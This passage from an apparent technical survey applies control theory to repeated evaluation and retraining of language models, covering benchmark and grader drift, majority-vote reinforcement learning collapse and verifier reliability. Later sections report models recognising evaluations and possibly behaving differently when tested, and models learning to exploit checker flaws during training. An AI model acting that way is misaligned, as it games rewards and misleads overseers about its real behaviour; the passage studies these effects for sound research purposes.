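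The programming result depended even more on the scoring. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which made the testing website reject it. Once these marks were removed, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in the earlier version to 70% in the June version. That gain is uncertain because each rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Even so, a developer who responded to the original scores by training the model to program better would have been fixing the wrong problem.

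### An audit of open models

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for similar changes in four families of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They tested three versions from each family on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, using the same 200 questions per benchmark and three prompt templates. From one version to the next, scores moved by an average of 8.00 points, and 19 of the 40 changes were declines.

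Fan and colleagues estimated how much of this could be chance by simulating versions that did not differ. For each family, benchmark and template, they pooled the three versions' answers into a single success rate, then used that rate to draw each version's score at random. Over 5,000 simulations, the average change was 2.22 points, and one simulation in a thousand exceeded 3.30.

The simulation treats the three templates as independent, which may understate the noise. If all three always produced the same answers, each score would in effect rest on 200 answers instead of 600, and the simulated average change would be about 4 points, half the observed average. Leaving out any one benchmark or family kept the observed average between 6.36 and 9.43 points.

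However, this reference does not include variation between training runs. In the Greek-language study described earlier, scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across seeds, so two runs of the same recipe would differ by about 5 points on average. The audit therefore gives good evidence that a score does not carry over to the next version, but it can't distinguish intended changes from accidental ones. Fan and colleagues conclude only that scores don't carry over, and they advise retesting every new release.

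The sample was also limited to models with no more than 12 billion parameters, all run in a compressed 4-bit form. Four of the five benchmarks differed from their standard versions, and two of those four used rule-assigned labels. The last two Yi models came out at the same time and differ in size, so the step between them is not really a revision. Size was not the main cause of the changes, though, since changes between models of equal size still averaged 7.68 points.

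The scoring method may also have contributed. One template asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the researchers cut replies off at 64 tokens and took the last option letter as the answer, so a model that reasons at length could be cut off before reaching its conclusion. Gemma's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, rose from 30.3% to 65.0% from one version to the next. BBQ questions have three options, so the first score is close to chance, and the increase may partly reflect how the newer model presents its answers.

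### Telling a changed product from a changed grader

Many companies have a language model continuously grade their product's answers. When the average grade falls, the product may have become worse, or the grader may have changed because its provider updated it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these causes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already rated. In the main setup, the set contains 200 answers, and the current grader scores one chosen at random for every five new items from the product. Because changes to the product cannot alter the anchor answers, a lasting shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the human ratings must come from the grader.

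The test for such a shift works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, and each new reading multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(g₀ − g),

where g₀ is the original average gap, g is the new gap and λ is the size of the bet. Both gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ depends only on earlier readings. A second series with the opposite sign catches shifts in the other direction. If the grader has not changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often anyone looks. Li ran ten such series, one for each direction on five grading criteria, so keeping the total false-alarm rate below 10% required a stake of 100.

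A similar monitor tracks the product. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of items after the product alarm, the method attributes the change to the grader. Otherwise it attributes the change to the product.

Li tested this by replaying stored scores as streams of 1,200 items, with a change after item 300. In one test, a smaller and more lenient Gemini model replaced the original grader. The method detected the replacement in all 60 streams of assistant answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because the product monitor reacts only to falling scores and a lenient grader raises them.

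Stricter grading instructions are a harder test because they lower the scores of an unchanged product. With the anchor alarm allowed to come up to 300 items late, Li's method correctly identified a change in the grader in 110 of 120 streams of assistant answers and all 120 streams of summaries. In half of these streams, the product had also become worse. The method then reports only the grader change, so a team has to deal with the grader before it can find out whether the product got worse.

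The method depends on checking the anchors often enough. In a test with an artificial shift in the grader, Li used 50 anchors and scored one for every 20 items. The product monitor usually raised its alarm long before the anchor test did, and the method wrongly attributed the shift to the product in 48 of 60 streams. The main setup never made this error on the same data, but it identified only 41 of 60 real declines in the assistant's answers. Human ratings can also go out of date if people's standards change.

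### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

Li also tried a simpler procedure on the same anchor readings, which the paper calls the industry default without citing a survey. After each new reading, an ordinary significance test compares the average gap in a recent window with the original gap and raises an alarm if p is below 0.05. When nothing had changed, this procedure raised an alarm in 75% of the streams of assistant answers and 67% of the streams of summaries. The betting method did so in 3%.

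A threshold of 0.05 limits the false-alarm rate to 5% for a single test at a point chosen in advance, but the procedure ran about 240 tests per stream, one at each anchor reading. With k independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which reaches 75% at k = 27. Neighbouring windows share most of their readings, so the 240 tests were not independent and were about as likely to produce at least one false alarm as 27 independent tests.

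The wider limits of a control chart reduce this problem but do not remove it. A reading from a stable, normally distributed process falls outside three standard deviations 0.27% of the time, so 240 independent readings have a 48% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A team that retrains its model after every alarm repeats the mistake in the funnel experiment each time an alarm is false, because it adjusts a process that has not changed.

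Protecting against false alarms slows detection. When the repeated test detected the lenient grader in the assistant streams, it typically took 130 items from the product, compared with 498 for the betting method. A standard change detector that Li calibrated to a 10% false-alarm rate found this grader in only 8% of the streams.

### Uncertainty in a system card

Developers describe the safety tests of a major release in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety training) that each model refuses. In a test with images, OpenAI describes a lower score on hateful content as not statistically significant. These details help readers avoid treating small differences as real, but an interval calculated from one model's answers does not cover variation between checkpoints or training seeds.

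The card also illustrates errors that an interval does not cover. On 22 September, 19 days after publication, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the test. Such a mistake can shift every repetition in the same direction. OpenAI also warns readers not to compare the main safety scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test data change. It provides scores from the latest versions of older models for comparison. This is better than relying on old records, but a model's score can then differ between two cards because the model, the test, or both have changed.

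### Rounds that stay private

None of these records shows whether developers over-adjust. To find out, a researcher would need the score from every internal round, the change the developer made in response, and the next score. Developers rarely disclose these, or the changes they tried and rejected. A series of releases may skip dozens of rounds and includes only versions that someone judged good enough to release.

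The audit of open models contains 20 sequences of three published scores, one for each combination of model family and benchmark. In 11 of them (55%), the second change reversed the direction of the first. Reversals would occur 50% of the time if the changes were real, independent and measured without noise, about 67% of the time if the model stayed the same and only noise moved the scores, and about 73% of the time if developers adjusted the model to correct fully for every noisy score. With 20 sequences, the observed rate is compatible with all three. The scores also do not show whether the developers were adjusting their models to these benchmarks at all.

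## How changing models limit the transfer of control theory

Published scores don't show whether developers over-adjust, so the value of control theory for model tuning depends on how well its assumptions fit models. The drift formulas allow for a model that never stays on target by itself, but they assume that its response to training stays the same from one round to the next.

### Two senses of "non-stationary"

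A process is non-stationary if its statistical properties change over time. The drifting model in the earlier formulas is non-stationary, but only its level changes. In every round, the drift has variance q, the test noise is σ, and a planned correction of one point moves the model by one point on average.

Del Castillo and Göb explicitly assume that the random shocks in their two-response process have a known, constant covariance matrix and that a known gain matrix links the settings to the responses. They set the gain matrix to the identity, noting that this loses no generality because an operator can rescale the settings, which a developer can do only if they know the true matrix.

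The second sense of the word covers changes in the response to a correction, in the noise, or in the measuring instrument. Retraining can cause all three. A change in the noise is the least serious. If a model's success rate on equally hard questions rises from 50% to 90%, test noise falls from 1.5 points to 0.9. With the drift of the earlier examples, the best gain then rises from 0.2 to 0.31, but a developer who keeps the old gain has a typical error of only 0.63 points, compared with 0.60 at the new best gain.

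### A response that changes

Suppose a model moves b points for every point of planned correction. The true error after an adjustment is then

u′ = (1 − bG)u − bGε,

so the effective gain is bG, and the loop is stable only if bG lies between 0 and 2.

If a team plans a gain of 0.8 and then switches to a new base model that responds three times as strongly, the effective gain is 2.4, and each correction multiplies the deviation by 1 − 2.4 = −1.4. Over five rounds, a deviation of 1 point becomes −1.4, 2.0, −2.7, 3.8 and then −5.4 points, even with perfect tests. The table gives the typical error with the usual noise of 1.5 points and drift of a third of a point per round.

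| Planned gain | Response a third of the expected size | Response as expected | Response three times the expected size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 2.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 1.27 | grows without limit |

A low gain therefore limits the harm from misjudging the model's response as well as from noise. At a gain of 0.2, the team can misjudge the response by a factor of three in either direction and still do better than it would by fully correcting a model that had not changed.

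The response may also vary unpredictably from one round to the next. If it averages 1 with a standard deviation of k, the variance of the error stays finite only for gains below 2/(1 + k²). When k is 1, the gain must be below 1, so even correcting each reading in full, which is a gain of 1, is unstable.

A dead band offers less protection than one might expect, because when the developer does adjust, they try to remove the whole forecast deviation. If the model responds three times as strongly as intended, an adjustment at the upper limit L moves it to −2L. The forecast gives new readings only partial weight, so the error does not grow indefinitely, but the model keeps swinging to about 1.5L on either side even without further noise or drift. In the refusal example, that is 2.4 points on either side, and the developer retrains about every five rounds instead of every 22.

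Several studies suggest that a model's response to training changes, though none measures b for a developer's loop. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pre-training makes a model's parameters more fragile under later updates and can lower its performance after fine-tuning. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared checkpoints from successive training stages of the open Olmo models. Steering, which directly changes a model's internal activations, had a larger effect at each later stage.

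Learning can also become harder through loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes unable to learn new information. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports signs of this in models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, and the smaller ones deteriorated earlier. The signs appeared even when the training data were stationary, so keeping the data the same doesn't guarantee that a model will keep responding to training in the same way. These models are tiny by current standards, and the result may not hold for models thousands of times as large.

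These findings are compatible because fragility concerns damage to what a model already does, while plasticity concerns what it can still learn. A model could be fragile and also have lost plasticity, in which case each correction would produce less of the intended change and more side effects.

### Disturbances that depend on the adjustment

The formulas treat each round's drift as independent of the developer's adjustments. In repeated training on human feedback, a model's answers also shape the next reward model, as Gauthier and colleagues showed. This makes q harder to estimate. A developer who freezes a model for ten rounds can measure drift caused by changes in users and surrounding software, but not drift that occurs only when someone adjusts the model.

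Training a model on its own majority vote is an extreme case. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) analyses this method, which needs no answer key. The model writes several answers to a problem, usually eight, and every answer that agrees with the most common one gets a reward of 1. The others get 0. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of the KL penalty, fully optimising this reward would raise p to p*, where

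p*/(1 − p*) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p).

Each round thus raises the odds of whichever answer is already ahead, right or wrong. Real updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction. On one mathematics problem, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% to 39.4% after ten steps and to 99.8% after fifty. If chance puts a wrong answer ahead early in training, later rounds reinforce it, whereas each new miss in the funnel is independent of the last.

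Measures that normally reduce noise did little good or made matters worse. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and varied the settings:

- **More votes.** With 32 answers per problem, training collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With eight or fewer it remained stable for a full pass through the data. A larger vote measures the model's preference more precisely, but that preference may be wrong.
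- **A KL penalty.** This delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more variable.
- **Fresh rewards.** Training was most stable when the researchers made one update per batch of 64 problems. When they divided each batch into 64 successive updates, it collapsed within 20 steps. The later updates used rewards from an outdated version of the model, but there were also 64 times as many updates, so staleness may not be the only cause.

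Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Runs trained on at most 128 problems did not collapse within 600 steps, but runs trained on 512 or more did. Collapse is therefore not inevitable, but the formula for averaging independent noise leads to the wrong approach to preventing it.

### An instrument that changes with the model

Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these majority-vote runs, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, roughly one pass through the data, while the reward kept rising. Reward accuracy is the share of answers whose reward matches the one a correct answer key would give.

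The voting rule was the same throughout. Suppose the majority answer to a problem is wrong and makes up 30% of the model's answers, while the other 70% are various other wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the 30% but correctly gives the rest 0, so reward accuracy is 0.70. Once 95% of the answers match that wrong majority answer, reward accuracy is 0.05. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of rewards were. Reward accuracy can start that high only when the model's wrong answers vary, and training removes that variation.

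A separate language model used as a checker can also become less reliable when the answers it checks come from a stronger model. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models write answers and judge one another's without a reference answer. In mathematics, on problems where every model made at least one mistake, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Stronger models made fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, and their wrong answers were more coherent.

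J, the share of the true signal that remains after checker errors, can't exceed the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects, so it is at most 0.68 for the weaker model and 0.17 for the stronger one, Qwen3-32B. By the 1/J² rule, training Qwen3-32B with this checker would take at least 35 times as many answers as with a perfect one. But Zhou and colleagues compared models from different families rather than measuring one model as it improved.

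Evidence from a single training run is scarcer. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which a language model graded medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrongly credited grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong grader. Gupta and Joshi regard declining accuracy as a hypothesis for checkers that have a reference answer.

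*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* recommends external checkers such as compilers and proof checkers, arguing that they stay equally reliable as models improve. These programs apply their rules consistently, but the rules may not capture everything the developer wants. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an attacker got patches known to be wrong past the tests on 18.4% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. Ordinary training does not necessarily exploit such gaps. In another study they cite, wrong programs that passed incomplete tests did not become more common over 800 steps.

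The anchor set described earlier, a fixed collection of answers with human ratings, would not reveal this kind of decline. An unchanged grader gives the old answers the same scores even as it scores more of the new ones incorrectly. Detecting the decline requires new human ratings of the current model's answers.

A test can also lose accuracy because the model recognises it as a test. Heidari and colleagues looked for this in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. A simple classifier could detect test recognition from the internal activations of every model, with a best score above 0.7 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. In the Olmo models, recognition was already present before fine-tuning, grew during supervised fine-tuning and then remained stable. The models' written remarks about being tested only partly matched their activations, so counting those remarks is an unreliable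 measure of recognition.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case training can raise its score without improving the behaviour users see. Suppose a model scores 5 points better on prompts it recognises as tests, and the share it recognises rises from 10% to 40%. The overall score then rises by 1.5 points, as much as the noise in a single reading, and repeating the test does not remove this error.

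### Side effects on other behaviours

Most of the earlier calculations cover one score at a time, as if a developer could correct each behaviour without affecting the others. Suppose a team corrects 20 scores, each with a gain of 0.8, and every correction also moves the other 19 scores a tenth as far in the same direction. If all 20 are too high, each score receives its own correction of 0.8 plus 19 × 0.08 = 1.52 from the others. The effective gain is 2.32, so the loop diverges even though each side effect is small. With a planned gain of 0.2, the effective gain would be 0.58 and the loop would be stable. Side effects in different directions would partly cancel.

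Real side effects are hard to predict. The majority-vote researchers also trained a model on single problems, this time rewarding its own confidence. On six of these problems, the answer with the highest reward was mostly wrong, yet each training run corrected the model's answers to two other problems. On the problem it trained on, the model usually just became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

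An average can also hide side effects. In a study of majority-vote training that Gupta and Joshi cite, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. Their average accuracy still stayed flat or rose, presumably because they solved the remaining problems more consistently. A developer who watched only the average would have seen no reason to intervene.

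This loss is a form of forgetting, in which new training removes an old ability, unlike loss of plasticity, which affects future learning. Earlier work cited in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* found that forgetting tends to increase with the distance between the model's output probabilities before and after training. In the majority-vote experiments, the KL divergence after 600 steps was 0.057 with 32 training problems and about twice that with 512. Training on the smaller set never collapsed in three seeds, while training on the larger set always did. A developer could use this distance as a warning sign, but it doesn't identify which behaviours have changed.

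### Changes that further training does not undo

An operator who turns a dial too far can usually turn it back. A developer who tunes a model too far can restore a saved checkpoint, but this does not bring back the old users, graders or preference data. Training in the opposite direction preserves some improvements made since the change but may not remove the change itself.

Khalifa and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, first trained six models to imitate written solutions, only 1.2% of which exploited a flaw in the checker. Two of the six began exploiting it within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without the first stage also learned the exploit, but their performance only stopped improving. These counts are too small to show that the first stage made the exploit more common, but the difference in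 severity suggests that a few bad examples can alter how a model responds to later training. Removing such examples before the first stage prevented the inherited problem.

The order of training can matter even when nothing is wrong with the data, whereas in the simple control equation two fixed corrections have the same total effect in either order. Under the same majority-vote reward, reward accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 200 for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B but stayed above 0.8 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already had supervised fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and a version with prior fine-tuning failed later. The paired models may differ in other ways, so this evidence about order is only suggestive.

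### Adaptive and dual control

Control engineers have long worked with machines whose response they did not know. In adaptive control, the operator re-estimates the response while the loop runs and recalculates each correction. A developer could do this by comparing planned changes with measured ones, but the data can be misleading.

Suppose b is really 1, the gain is set to its best value of 0.2, and a score comes out 5 points too high. The developer plans a correction of 1 point. At the best gain, successive scores are uncorrelated, so the next score is on target on average. The score has then fallen by 5 points after a 1-point correction, which suggests that b is 5, but 4 of those points were noise in the first score. To avoid this error, the developer has to retest the old model after deciding on the correction and compare the new model's score with that second score.

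Even with this precaution, estimating b takes a lot of training. The measured change contains noise from two tests, the adjustment error and one round of drift. With σ of 1.5, τ of 1 and the usual drift, its standard deviation is √(4.5 + 1 + 0.11), or 2.4 points. Estimating b to within about 0.25 takes 22 retraining runs with planned changes of 2 points, but only four with planned changes of 5 points. A well-tuned loop typically makes corrections of a third of a point, which provide so little information about its response that the estimate would take about 800 rounds. A threefold change in b is easier to detect, and two runs with planned changes of 2 points would usually reveal it.

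The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum addressed this conflict in 1960 with dual control, in which each adjustment serves both to correct the system and to learn how it responds. Suppose b is equally likely to be 1 or 3 and the model is m points off target. With one round left, further learning has no use, and the best planned correction is 0.4m, which leaves either 0.6m or −0.2m. With many rounds left, a larger first correction may be worthwhile because its result helps distinguish the two cases. Calculating the best compromise is usually impractical because the operator has to consider every possible result and what they would learn from it.

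Part of this problem is easier with AI models than in a factory. A factory has to experiment on the process that makes its products, while a developer can make a large test change to a copy of the model and never release it. The test uses computing time but does not expose users to a worse model. The estimated response applies to that checkpoint, though, and the next major training stage may change it again.

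*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* describes one such probe. The researchers trained copies of seven models on majority votes until reward accuracy fell below 1%, which took between 14 and 195 steps. Models that took more steps to reach that point also gained more from ordinary training with correct rewards. The probes needed no answer key and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs. They help a developer rank base models, but they don't give a value of b, and the sample of seven models is small.

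The other assumptions require different data:

- **Independent disturbances.** The developer has to compare models that receive corrections with copies that don't, in the same surroundings and over several rounds. One pair is not enough, because the adjustment error could account for the difference.
- **A stable instrument.** If a checker accepts 90% of right answers and half of wrong ones, estimating J to within 0.05 takes about 136 right answers and 136 wrong ones with trusted labels. The developer has to collect new ones as the model changes, but needs no extra training runs.
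- **Separable behaviours.** Measuring side effects of a tenth to within 0.05 takes about 90 runs with 5-point changes for each kind of correction, or 1,800 runs for 20 kinds. Training a copy on all 20 corrections together can reveal a dangerous combined effect in far fewer runs, but not which correction caused it.
- **Reversible changes.** The developer has to train a change and then its opposite, with several seeds, and compare the result with the original model on every behaviour of interest. A return to the old score on one test would not be enough.

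### Which results carry over

The table shows, assumption by assumption, which earlier results apply to models. A formula applies if a developer can measure the quantities in it and they stay roughly constant while the developer uses it.

| Assumption | Usable as a formula | Usable only as a direction | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, constant response | The stability condition 0 < bG < 2, if the developer knows an upper limit for b | Use a lower gain after a change of base model or training method | The exact best gain and dead-band width when b is unknown |
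| Disturbances independent of the adjustment | The drift formulas, for changes in users or software that would happen anyway | Correct less when readings are noisier | Averaging as a remedy when the model's own answers define the reward |
| Stable instrument | Run noise for a frozen model and a fixed test | Repeat a test before acting on it | Treating a score on target as proof that the behaviour is on target |
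| Separable behaviours | Joint correction of a few scores whose side effects the developer has measured | Make small changes and retest other behaviours | Choosing gains for dozens of scores one at a time |
| Reversible changes | Restoring a checkpoint, which recovers that model exactly | Correct problems in the data before training on them | Counting on a later correction to cancel an earlier one |
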